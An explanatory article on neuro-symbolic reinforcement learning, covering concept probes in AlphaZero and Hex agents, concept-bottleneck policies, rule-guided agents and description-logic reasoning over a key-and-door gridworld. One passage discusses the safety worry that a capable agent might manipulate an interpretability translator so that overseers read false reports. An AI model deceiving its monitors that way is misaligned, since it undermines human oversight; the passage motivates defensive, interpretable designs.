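# Neuro-symbolic concept-guided reinforcement learning with description logics and epistemic logics

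## What the proposal is and what it builds on

Neuro-symbolic concept-guided reinforcement learning is a proposal for making trained AI agents easier to understand and control. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts over time towards the actions that bring more of it. In most current systems a neural network chooses the actions, and it often comes to represent features of its task that nobody programmed in, such as that a particular door will open. The proposal is to write these features in a formal logic, use a reasoner (a program that computes what logically follows from given statements) to work out their consequences, and use those consequences to explain, constrain or guide the agent. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules are called neuro-symbolic. The two candidate families of logic are description logics, which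 describe sets of objects and the relations between them, and epistemic logics, which have operators for what an agent knows or believes.

### An agent in a grid

In an example task, an agent moves one cell at a time through a walled grid towards a goal cell. Locked doors block its way, and each opens only with a key of the same colour. Some cells contain pits. The agent cannot see them, but every cell directly above, below or beside a pit has a draught, and no other cell does. The keys and doors come from DoorKey, a small test environment that appears in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and several other papers on logic and reinforcement learning. The pits and draughts come from the wumpus world, an old textbook exercise in logical inference.

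The *state* is the whole situation at one moment: where the agent stands, which keys it carries, which doors are open, where the pits are. An *action* is a move, picking up a key, or opening a door. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, say 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a pit (which ends the attempt) and 0 otherwise. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* π is the rule by which the agent chooses an action. Its value from a state *s* is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect by following it:

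$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

With γ at 0.99, a goal 20 steps away is worth about 0.82 now and one 40 steps away about 0.67, so a good policy takes the shorter route unless it is dangerous.

The agent in the grid receives only an *observation* of the state: the keys, doors and walls within view, and whether there is a draught in its cell. Two states with pits in different places can produce the same observation but require different actions. This is called partial observability, and it means a good policy has to depend on the agent's past observations as well as its current one.

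Suppose the agent starts in the bottom-left corner, cell (1,1), where the column comes first. There is no draught, so neither neighbour, (2,1) or (1,2), holds a pit. The agent steps right to (2,1) and finds a draught, so there is a pit in (3,1), in (2,2), or in both. It goes back and then up to (1,2), where there is no draught, so (2,2) has no pit and (3,1) must have one. Reaching this conclusion requires combining several observations with the rule about draughts.

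For a very small grid, a table could hold the value of every action in every state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) explains that this lets the agent estimate values for states it has never encountered. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Other methods, such as proximal policy optimisation, train a network that outputs the probabilities of the actions directly. Either way, the finished policy is a large array of numbers. Even if it reliably avoids (3,1), nobody could tell from the numbers whether it tracks the location of the pit or avoids that square because the pits in training happened to lie along the bottom edge.

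### Four steps and three aims

The proposal has four steps, and the grid shows what each would involve.

1. Find the learned concepts. A learned concept is a pattern in the network's activations that tracks some property of the situation. Researchers run the policy through many situations, record the activations, and look for a pattern that appears when, for example, the agent carries a key that fits the door in front of it.
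2. Write them as symbols. The pattern gets a name, such as "openable door", and a place in a vocabulary that relates it to other terms: keys, colours, what opens with what.
3. Derive what follows. A reasoner combines the symbols that currently hold with the general rules. The argument that put a pit in (3,1) is a derivation of this kind.
4. Feed the result back. The agent may get it as an extra input, as a change to its reward or as a block on the move into (3,1). Or a human overseer may get it, perhaps as a warning that the network's own pattern for "safe cell" is active for a cell that must hold a pit.

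Acharya and colleagues sort neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning systems into three groups by how their neural and symbolic parts interact. In the first, the network extracts symbols, which narrows the search a symbolic program must do. In the second, the symbolic part supplies knowledge and the network makes the final decision. In the third, the two parts alternate. The full proposal belongs in the third group because it feeds its conclusions back to the network that supplied the concepts.

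People want different things from such a system, even when they describe it in the same vocabulary. They may want to explain the policy (why did the agent turn round at (2,1)?), check it (does the agent ever walk into a cell that must hold a pit?), or change it so that the agent stops doing so. Papers often conflate these aims, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another. For example, an explanation can read well but misdescribe the network, and a shield (a component that blocks or reweights actions according to a safety condition) can keep the agent out of every pit without explaining anything.

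In *SYMBXRL*, Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) studied deep reinforcement learning agents that allocate radio resources in mobile phone networks. They translated the agents' states and actions into terms of first-order logic, such as a term for a steep rise in the number of users, then counted which terms occur together and drew each agent's typical behavior as a graph. They also used this record to steer the agent. When the record contained an action that had earned more in a similar state, their system substituted that action for the agent's choice, which raised the median cumulative reward by 12% over the agent alone. This gain is no evidence that the terms correspond to anything inside the agent's neural network, because Duttagupta and colleagues translated only its inputs and outputs, not its activations.

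"Changing the policy" can mean several things. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a symbolic student to imitate a network and then replaced the network with the student on a live 5G testbed, where the student earned 78% of the network's cumulative reward on one task and 87% on another. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, rewrote a frozen policy as rules in the programming language Prolog and then edited the rules, keeping an edit only when an exact calculation showed that it raised the return. On a two-room key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, the edited program reached the best possible return in every run. The edits did not change the network, so each edit that improved on it also made the program a less accurate description of it.

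### Where the idea comes from

The earliest work the proposal builds on is relational reinforcement learning, from around 2000. It describes a state by its objects and the relations between them (for example, one block is on another) instead of a fixed list of numbers. The agent uses these descriptions to learn how valuable an action is, so what it learns about one arrangement of blocks can apply to another. The programmer supplied the relations, and there was no neural network whose concepts had to be identified.

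Deep learning offered a way to get symbols from raw data, and Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, called for combining it with symbolic methods. They complained that deep reinforcement learning needs too much data, fails on tasks only slightly different from the training task, cannot plan, and is opaque. In their design, a neural "back end" turns pixels into symbols and a symbolic "front end" learns which actions to take. They wanted such a system to recognise new situations as similar to old ones at an abstract level, use representations that combine freely like the parts of a sentence, start with some common sense about the world, and learn causal rules. For the common sense, they suggested adding an ontology to the system's language. An ontology is a set of logical statements that define a vocabulary and relate its terms, which is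 close to what description logic offers.

Their prototype played a simple game of collecting crosses and avoiding circles. They trained a small autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) on 5,000 random pictures of game objects, and used its activations to find the objects in each frame and sort them by type. The program then tracked each object, recorded its position relative to nearby objects, and learned a separate table of action values for each pair of object types. When the objects were placed at random, about 70% of those the symbolic agent collected were crosses, compared with about 50%, or chance, for a DQN after 1,000 rounds of training. When the layout was the same in every game, the DQN reached 100% and the symbolic agent stayed near 70%.

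The symbolic agent therefore did better than the DQN when it had to generalise, but worse when it could memorise. The comparison covers only one toy game and one DQN implementation, and Garnelo and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype does very little high-level reasoning. The more important limit for the present proposal is that the symbols came from an autoencoder that had learned to reconstruct pictures and had no part in choosing actions. Its activations therefore show which shapes are on the screen, but not what a policy represents.

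Another motive comes from AI safety. In 2023 some safety researchers argued for architectures that people can interpret by construction, as an alternative to training an opaque network and trying to decode it afterwards. Most ways of reading a network put a translator between the computation and the person. In one research agenda, eliciting latent knowledge, the translator is a second trained system that reports the first one's latent knowledge. The researchers' main worry was that a capable agent might manipulate the translator, so that the human overseer would read a false report. If the agent's basic computation ran on a structure that people can read directly, such as a graph, an attempt to deceive would have to appear in the graph too. They also wanted separate functions in separate modules, so that people could trace an output to the module that produced it. They recommended starting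 with a system small enough to understand, predicting what it will learn, and testing the prediction before making the system bigger.

They treated neuro-symbolic systems as their best current guess at such an architecture, not as a requirement. They also conceded that some re-encoding for human readers may be unavoidable, and that an agent which had to think in human language might lose flexibility or precision. Whether symbolic systems can compete with ordinary networks is a separate dispute. Their argument is about design, not an experimental finding, and it favours agents that compute in symbols from the start. It applies only partly to the four-step proposal, which reads learned concepts out of an ordinary network and so reintroduces a translator between the agent and its overseer. That translator is a fixed procedure that people can inspect, which is better than a second intelligent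 system, but a bad translation still misleads the overseer even when the agent is not trying to deceive.

### Whether anyone has built the whole loop

A literature search found no system that carries out all four steps. The newest papers in the search date from July 2026. The search did not properly cover attempts to couple description-logic reasoners to deep reinforcement learning, so an exception may exist there. Elsewhere, the parts exist separately, with fairly consistent gaps between them.

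Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) carried out one part of the proposal, finding learned concepts and writing them as symbols, in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They defined simple properties of a state by hand, joined them with "and", "or" and "not", and searched for the formula that best matched when each neuron was active. In a network trained to play blackjack, one neuron was active in almost exactly the situations where the player's cards add up to between 17 and 21. The overlap was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The network is small, but it determines the agent's policy by estimating the value of each action. Jiang and colleagues did not use a reasoner to draw conclusions from the formulas or feed anything back to the agent.

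In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) built a policy network from units that behave like soft versions of "and" and "or". After training, they pruned the network and rounded its weights so that it could be read as a logic program. For deterministic policies, they could also edit the program and load it back into the network. Of the work in this group, this comes closest to changing the network itself through logic. The method works because the network has a suitable structure from the start, which an ordinary policy network lacks, and a person decides on the edits. *GRAIL* (2026) addresses grounding, the link between a symbol and the observations that make it true. Its agent starts with relational symbols such as "left" and "right" and learns what they should mean through play, rather than starting with a learned concept and looking for its name. The results vary by game.

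Other work starts with the feedback, using logical rules to guide training. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* takes this approach, and *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for a DQN, with rules such as picking up a key if it has the same colour as a door. A reasoner derives the recommended actions from the rules, and the agent favours them while exploring. The rules are supplied from outside rather than extracted from what the agent's network has learned to represent.

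The closest method to the full loop is LEGIBLE, from *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025). They ran trained DQN agents in six versions of Pac-Man and five driving simulations and mined rules from the agents' behaviour, such as "the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north". They then generalised each rule with handwritten relations. In Pac-Man these were quarter turns, which produce the matching rules for east, south and west. They enforced the generalised rules while the agent played. If the reward rose significantly, they had found a weakness where the agent had learned the right behaviour in one direction but not in the others.

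Between 5% and 16% of the generalised rule sets exposed a weakness, depending on the environment. Random rules did better in three of the driving simulations, so the hand-written relations were not always the right ones. Combining the useful rule sets raised the average score in the smallest Pac-Man level from about 1,024 to 1,269, while training the agent for twice as long left it at about 1,018. The gain was marginal in one driving simulation of a road intersection. LEGIBLE serves all three aims to some degree, because the rules are readable, enforcing them tests the policy, and keeping the useful ones improves the agent's behaviour.

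It still differs from the proposal in the most important respects. Tappler and colleagues derive their rules from the agent's behaviour, so a rule about walls shows that the agent avoids them, but not whether any pattern in the network represents "wall". Their generalisation step applies a hand-written symmetry. It could turn a rule about north into a rule about east, but it could not combine a draught in (2,1) with still air in (1,2) to locate a pit. The rules also override the network's choices at run time without changing the network.

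## What a concept inside a trained policy is

LEGIBLE's rules describe what an agent does, but the proposal starts from concepts inside its network. In the grid with coloured keys and doors, someone who reports that a policy has the concept "openable door" could mean any of these things:

- The concept is *decodable*. From the network's activations alone, another program can tell whether the door ahead will open.
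- The concept is *used*. If someone changes the relevant activations, the agent acts as though the door itself had changed.
- The concept is *built in*. The designer gave the network a unit named "openable door", trained it to report that property, and made the choice of action depend on it.

A network can meet one of these conditions without the others. It may encode information that has no effect on its actions, and a named unit may not track what it is named after. Anyone who wants to explain or steer a policy needs to know which concepts it uses, but most of the evidence concerns decoding, which is much easier to measure than use.

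### Decoding a concept with a probe

The standard tool is a *linear probe*, a small model that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer. Researchers record these activations in many situations, each time as a list of numbers **z**, and label each situation with the true value *c* of the concept. They then fit one weight per activation, plus a constant:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

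For a yes-or-no concept, researchers pass the result through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns it into a probability. If the probe predicts *c* accurately in situations it was not fitted on, the concept is linearly decodable from that layer. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept from whatever raw information passes through the layer, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

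The best-known study of this kind in reinforcement learning is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). It looks for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game only by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, which is a policy, and a prediction of the result. During play, a tree search uses these outputs to examine possible continuations. The study probes only the network, without the search.

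Each concept was a function that computes a number from a position. Some were simple, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, mobility, threats and the total score, came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. McGrath and colleagues added 116 of their own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested the probes for continuous concepts on another 30,000. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 main layers and for many copies of the network saved during a million-step training run.

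Each layer has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to fit accidents in the data, so they added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + |b|\right)$$

Probes for continuous concepts were scored by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. From training step 64,000 onwards, probes on the network's activations after ten layers predicted Stockfish's total score with an *r*² above 0.75. Many concepts started to become decodable at around step 32,000, when the network's move choices were also changing fast. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to decode from one layer to the next, which suggests that the network computes them over several layers. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were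 hard to decode anywhere.

The input already contains all the information about a position, so a network can only make some of it easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted the same probes to the raw board. The number of pieces each side has can be decoded from the raw board, so finding it in a later layer does not show that the network learned it. They also replaced the concept's values with random numbers, to check that the probes could not fit just anything.

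In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors, it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out a capture that is about to happen, because Stockfish's search will find it a move later. There is more reason for AlphaZero's network to account for it. The probe seems to have been measuring a concept in AlphaZero's activations that is close to Stockfish's score but different from it.

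### From decoding to use

That mismatch is a mild case of a general problem. Suppose the agent in the grid never carries a key of the wrong colour in any recorded situation. "Carries a key" and "carries a key that fits" are then true in exactly the same situations, so a probe for the second will succeed on a network that represents only the first. Testing on new situations from the same source does not help, so the tester has to create one where the two concepts differ, such as an agent carrying a red key in front of a blue door.

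Even when a probe correctly detects information in a policy, that information may not affect what the policy does. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studies this question in an AlphaZero-style agent trained on Hex, a game in which two players fill hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The paper uses nine patterns that Hex players learn. In a *bridge*, for example, two of a player's pieces share two empty neighbouring cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. A *dead cell* can no longer affect the result, so filling it wastes a move.

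They fitted probes on 2,500 generated boards per pattern. As a control, they fitted other probes on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys the geometry of the game. They then tested the agent's behaviour on 100 boards per pattern. For the bridge and similar patterns, they arranged each board so that the agent wins if it answers the opponent's moves as the pattern requires and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which the probes also detected less well, and wasted a move in 25% of those tests. Such an agent is not penalised for a wasted move if it still wins.

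The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the tree search finds the right replies first, and that the network learns the pattern later as it trains to imitate the search. An agent can therefore act as if it had a concept that its network does not yet represent. They did not check whether the agent errs on the same boards where the probe fails, and they did not change any activations.

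To show that a policy uses a concept, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the situation and watching how the agent responds. In chess this soon becomes difficult, because the rules link concepts to each other. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so an edit that changes "the queen can be captured" also changes "the king is in check".

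The other way is to change the activations. If **v** is the direction in activation space that goes with the concept, scaled to length 1, one can delete the concept or strengthen it:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - (\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{v} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The rest of the network then runs on **z**′ instead of **z**. If deleting the "openable door" direction makes the agent turn away from a door it could have opened, and deleting a random direction of similar size does not, the policy very probably uses the "openable door" direction. That direction may still represent a confounder such as "carries a key", whose deletion could have the same effect. **z**′ may also be unlike anything the network produces in normal play, in which case the later layers may produce meaningless outputs.

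Deleting a concept from a policy can show that it matters more or less than its frequency of use suggests. In one set of experiments on game-playing agents with discrete internal concepts, researchers deleted concepts one at a time. The win rate dropped by only 9.4% without the most frequently used concept, which was active 33% of the time. Deleting another concept, active only 15% of the time, cut the win rate from 100% to about 52%.

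### Concepts that have no name yet

A probe can detect only concepts that researchers specify in advance. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people do not have. They used earlier training checkpoints to select complex positions, and looked for sparse directions in activation space that separate AlphaZero's preferred line of play from inferior ones.

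Most directions found this way will be of no interest, so they kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network, after training on some example positions, got better at choosing AlphaZero's move in other examples of the same concept. It was new if activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than activations from human games did. They also intervened by amplifying concept directions inside the network.

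Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and tried further positions. All four improved, though the sample is small and practice with this kind of puzzle could account for part of the gain. The result is still unusual evidence that a direction in a policy's activations can correspond to something a person can learn and apply.

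The method helps the four-step proposal by finding concepts that no handwritten vocabulary contains, but it produces a vector and a set of examples rather than a definition that a reasoner could use. The grandmasters' improvement does not provide a definition either. The search also covered only sparse linear directions, and Schut and colleagues note that other concepts may be non-linear.

### Matching single neurons to formulas

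Jiang and colleagues, whose blackjack neuron for totals from 17 to 21 came up earlier, get closer to a definition. Their formulas combine *atomic concepts* such as "the dealer shows a 9". A neuron counts as active when its activation is above zero. If *A* is the set of sampled states in which the neuron is active and *C* the set in which a formula is true, the match between them is the Jaccard score:

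$$J = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

There are far too many possible formulas to check, so the program builds them step by step. It combines or negates shorter formulas, keeps the ten best, and repeats this up to a length of five. Jiang and colleagues ran this on a layer of 64 neurons, using 10,000 states for each task. In a simulated spacecraft landing, one neuron was active when either leg touched the ground. Other neurons had longer formulas that combined speed, position and angle.

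A high score can mislead when the formula is true of most states. One blackjack neuron matched "the player's total is not 9, 10 or 11" with a score of 0.89. That formula is true of most hands, so any neuron that is active on most hands would match it well, whatever it tracks. A comparison with shuffled states, like the control in the Hex study, would show how much of the score comes from this overlap.

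To test whether the agent uses these neurons, Jiang and colleagues changed the state. With a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, the neuron for high totals had an activation of 2.04 and the agent took no more cards. When they lowered the total to 14, the activation fell to −1.03 and the agent took another card. They read this as confirmation that the formula captures the network's logic. The test confirms that the neuron responds to the total, but it doesn't show that this neuron caused the change of action, because lowering the total also changes every other neuron that depends on it.

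The neuron's weights add 0.371 times its activation to the value of sticking and 0.157 times to the value of taking a card. At an activation of 2.04, it therefore adds about 0.44 more to the value of sticking, if nothing else alters the signal on the way. Whether that is enough to make the agent stick depends on the other 63 neurons. The direct test would be to leave the total at 20, set this neuron to zero, and see whether the agent still sticks.

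### Networks with a layer of named concepts

A designer can avoid much of this detective work by building the concepts in. A *concept bottleneck* splits the policy into two functions. The first, *g*, turns the state into a list of concept values, and the second, *f*, chooses an action from that list and nothing else:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

Anyone can then easily intervene by overwriting a value on the list and seeing what *f* outputs. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used an early version in this way to detect whether agents in a team had learned to coordinate. The bottleneck guarantees that the action depends on the list as a whole, but not that any particular concept on it matters or has the right value.

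*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents called SCoBots, which have two such layers in a row. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second applies handwritten functions to them, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small network learns to choose actions from these values. A decision tree then replaces the network, so a person can follow each decision as a series of comparisons. On most of nine Atari games, the agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks trained for the same number of frames.

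In Pong, the player moves a paddle to meet the ball, but the tree showed that the agent set its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle during random play. They suggest that the paddle is also the steadier cue, since the ball flickers on the screen.

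They then made the opponent invisible but kept it in the game. The SCoBots dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep agents, including some trained with a different algorithm. Importance maps, a common way of showing which parts of an image affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that played properly. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again, the new agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

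This result is the strongest evidence in the area that named concepts are useful in practice, because it uncovered a previously unknown fault in a very familiar game and the names showed how to repair it. It also shows how badly a probe could mislead, since a linear probe for the ball's height would probably have succeeded on a network that tracked only the opponent's paddle.

Much of the clarity of SCoBots comes from what their designers supplied. In the experiments, a separate tool read the objects from the game's memory, so the agent never had to learn to recognize them. Most agents with neural action selectors coped when the researchers added noise to the positions and hid 5% of the objects, but such input is still very different from raw images. Other researchers have since begun to combine the design with learned object extraction. The designers also wrote the relations by hand, and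 without them the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games. A list of objects and distances also describes a maze poorly, which is why Delfosse and colleagues name Ms. Pac-Man as a game their concepts do not yet cover.

If the network has to learn the concepts from images, someone has to label the images. Earlier methods assumed a correct label for every state the agent meets in training, which can mean millions of labels. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to a few hundred or a few thousand in three ways. It alternates between training *g* and training *f*, so that the labelled states come from the agent's current behaviour as well as its early behaviour. It skips most of the states in a run, since neighbouring ones are nearly identical. It also trains several copies of the concept predictor and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most.

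One test environment was DoorKey, with 12 concepts: the agent's position and direction, the positions of the key and the door, whether the door is open, and whether the agent can move in each of four directions. With 300 labels, the policy earned 99% of the best achievable reward and got 5% of the concept values wrong. The earlier method used four million labels to reach 100% with almost no errors. In two examples, changing only the "door open" value changed the agent's action, so the policy uses that concept in at least some situations. When GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, supplied the labels, about 30% of them were wrong and the reward fell to 83%, though newer models may well do better.

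The Pong results show that high reward gives little assurance that the values in a named layer are right. With 1,000 labels, the policy earned 99% of the best achievable reward although 65% of its concept values were wrong. With 5,000 labels, the errors fell to 24% and the reward barely changed. Some of these errors are harmless, because the ball's position along one axis can take 176 values and a miss by one pixel counts as an error. But a policy can also learn to swap the meanings of two units and still play well, so anyone who plans to pass such values to a reasoner has to check them separately.

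One compromise for an existing policy is *policy distillation*, in which a second model learns to imitate the first. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) combines this with concepts, which spares the designer from training an agent from scratch under the constraints of a bottleneck. But as with the symbolic student on the 5G testbed, the concepts belong to the copy. If the copy stops at a door because its "openable" unit is off, the original may have stopped for another reason. Even perfect agreement between their actions cannot show whether their reasons match, because different computations can produce the same choices. Testing this would require looking for the copy's concepts in the original's activations and intervening there.

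### Lists without relations

Nearly all of these methods produce a list of concepts without the relations between them. Each probe in the AlphaZero study is a separate model, so the results don't show that a fork is a kind of threat. Schut and colleagues did draw a graph of how their concepts relate, but a link between activation patterns is not a statement such as "every fork is a threat", from which one can draw further conclusions.

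In DoorKey, the agent can by definition move right only if the cell to its right is free, and a cell with a closed door is not free. Suppose the network outputs that the agent is at (2,2), that the door is at (3,2), that the door is closed, and that the agent can move right. At least one of these values must be wrong, but the policy cannot detect the contradiction because a separate output produces each value and no rule connects them. With 5% of the values wrong, checking for such contradictions could be an easy way to catch errors that no one has labelled.

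Jiang and colleagues use "and", "or" and "not", but their formulas apply to the state as a whole. They can express "the agent carries a red key and the door is red". To express "the agent carries a key that opens this door" for any number of keys and doors, they would need a separate clause for every combination, and a new formula whenever someone adds a colour. SCoBots include relations between objects, but only as measurements used to choose an action. They have no general statements about distance or speed from which a program could derive anything. Some researchers label neurons in image classifiers with terms from an ontology, which also supplies the relations between them. For policies, the vocabulary would have to cover kinds of objects, the relations between them, and rules that hold for all of them.

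## Description logic as a language for concepts

The formulas that Jiang and colleagues matched to neurons describe a state as a whole, whereas a description logic describes the objects in the state and the relations between them. One expression can cover any number of keys and doors. The logic also includes general statements, from which a reasoner can derive new ones.

Description logics descend from the semantic networks and frame systems of the 1970s, in which labelled nodes and links stood for sets of things and their relations. Krisnadhi and Hitzler, in their encyclopedia entry *Description Logics*, explain that those systems did not define exactly what a link meant, so structures that looked identical could behave differently. Description logics define the meaning mathematically. They now underlie OWL, the standard language for writing ontologies on the web.

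In description logic (DL), a "concept" is an expression that stands for a set of objects. A *DL concept* is different in kind from a learned concept, and the logic does not connect the two. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks point out in their introduction, also titled *Description Logics*, that a name has no intrinsic meaning for a reasoner. If someone labels a pattern "Key", the reasoner can draw conclusions about Key only from the statements in the ontology.

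### The logic ALC

Most introductions start with ALC, the smallest description logic with unrestricted "and", "or" and "not". Its vocabulary has *concept names* such as Door, Key and Agent, *role names* such as opensWith and heldBy, and *individual names* such as d1, k1 and a. *A Parameterized Complexity View on Description Logic Reasoning* (de Haan, 2018) gives the usual rules for building expressions. The simplest expressions are the concept names, ⊤ and ⊥. If C and D are expressions and R is a role name, then ¬C, C ⊓ D, C ⊔ D, ∃R.C and ∀R.C are also expressions.

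An *interpretation* I gives these symbols a meaning. It consists of a non-empty set of objects Δ, the domain, and a function that assigns an object to each individual name, a set of objects to each concept name and a set of ordered pairs to each role name. The sets for longer expressions then follow:

| Expression | In words | The set it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ and ⊥ | everything; nothing | Δ; the empty set |
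| ¬C | not C | the objects in Δ that are not in Cᴵ |
| C ⊓ D | C and D | the objects in both Cᴵ and Dᴵ |
| C ⊔ D | C or D | the objects in Cᴵ, in Dᴵ or in both |
| ∃R.C | some R is C | each x with at least one y such that (x, y) is in Rᴵ and y is in Cᴵ |
| ∀R.C | all R are C | each x such that every y with (x, y) in Rᴵ is in Cᴵ |

An example state contains an agent a, two doors and two keys. The agent holds key k1, which opens d1, and key k2, which opens d2, lies on the floor. In this state, the concept ∃heldBy.Agent denotes {k1}, and Key ⊓ ¬∃heldBy.Agent denotes {k2}, the set of keys still to collect.

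The expression ∀opensWith.∃heldBy.Agent stands for {d1, a, k1, k2}, not only the doors for which the agent holds every key. It includes the agent and the keys because nothing opens them, and "all" is true of an empty collection. Krötzsch and colleagues call overlooking this a common error. Adding Door ⊓ ∃opensWith.⊤ restricts the expression to doors that have at least one key.

### General statements and particular facts

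An ontology in ALC has two parts. The *TBox* holds general statements, such as C ⊑ D, which means every C is a D, and C ≡ D, which means C and D contain the same objects. The *ABox* holds facts about individuals, such as Key(k1) or opensWith(d1, k1).

For the grid, the TBox could define a passable door as a door that opens with some key that an agent holds:

PassableDoor ≡ Door ⊓ ∃opensWith.(Key ⊓ ∃heldBy.Agent)

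The ABox has five facts: Door(d1), Key(k1), Agent(a), opensWith(d1, k1) and heldBy(k1, a). The derivation works from the inside of the definition outwards.

1. From heldBy(k1, a) and Agent(a), k1 belongs to ∃heldBy.Agent.
2. With Key(k1), it belongs to Key ⊓ ∃heldBy.Agent.
3. With opensWith(d1, k1), d1 belongs to ∃opensWith.(Key ⊓ ∃heldBy.Agent).
4. With Door(d1), d1 meets the whole definition, so PassableDoor(d1).

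A *model* of the ontology is an interpretation in which every statement of the ontology is true. A statement follows from the ontology if it is true in every model, as PassableDoor(d1) is. If the TBox used ⊑ instead of ≡, step 4 would fail because the statement would give only necessary conditions for being a passable door.

Krötzsch and colleagues also warn against expecting a TBox to reject bad data, as people used to databases often do. Suppose the TBox contains ∃opensWith.⊤ ⊑ Door, meaning that only doors open with anything, and a faulty detector outputs opensWith(k1, d1) instead of opensWith(d1, k1). The reasoner concludes that the key k1 is a door and reports no error. To expose the mistake, the TBox also needs Key ⊓ Door ⊑ ⊥, meaning that nothing is both a key and a door. Likewise, a reasoner can catch the contradictory DoorKey outputs in the last section only if someone has written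 down which concepts exclude each other.

### When a fact is missing

Without heldBy(k1, a), the four remaining facts are true in more than one model. In one, the agent still holds k1, and d1 is passable. In another, k1 lies on the floor, no other key opens d1, and d1 is not passable. Neither PassableDoor(d1) nor its negation is true in every model, so the reasoner can infer neither. Treating a missing fact as unknown in this way is called the *open-world assumption*.

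A system that makes the *closed-world assumption* treats anything it cannot find or derive as false. With no record that anyone holds k1 or that d1 has another key, it concludes that d1 is not passable. If heldBy(k1, a) is added later, the system must withdraw that conclusion. An open-world reasoner never has to withdraw a conclusion, because extra statements can only rule out models.

Under the open-world assumption, the negative answer requires stating that nothing but k1 opens d1 and that nobody holds k1. The explicit fact that agent a does not hold k1 is not enough, because another agent might hold it, or a second key that no fact mentions might open d1.

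The closed-world assumption suits a complete game state. If a simulator lists everything that is true and heldBy(k1, a) is not on the list, then the agent does not hold the key, but an open-world reasoner would treat this as unknown. Standard planning programs make the closed-world assumption about their states. *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies* (John and Koopmann, 2024) argues that this is unrealistic for agents with limited knowledge. For example, an agent that treats its own observations as complete would infer that there is no pit in (3,1) because it has never seen one there, and might walk in.

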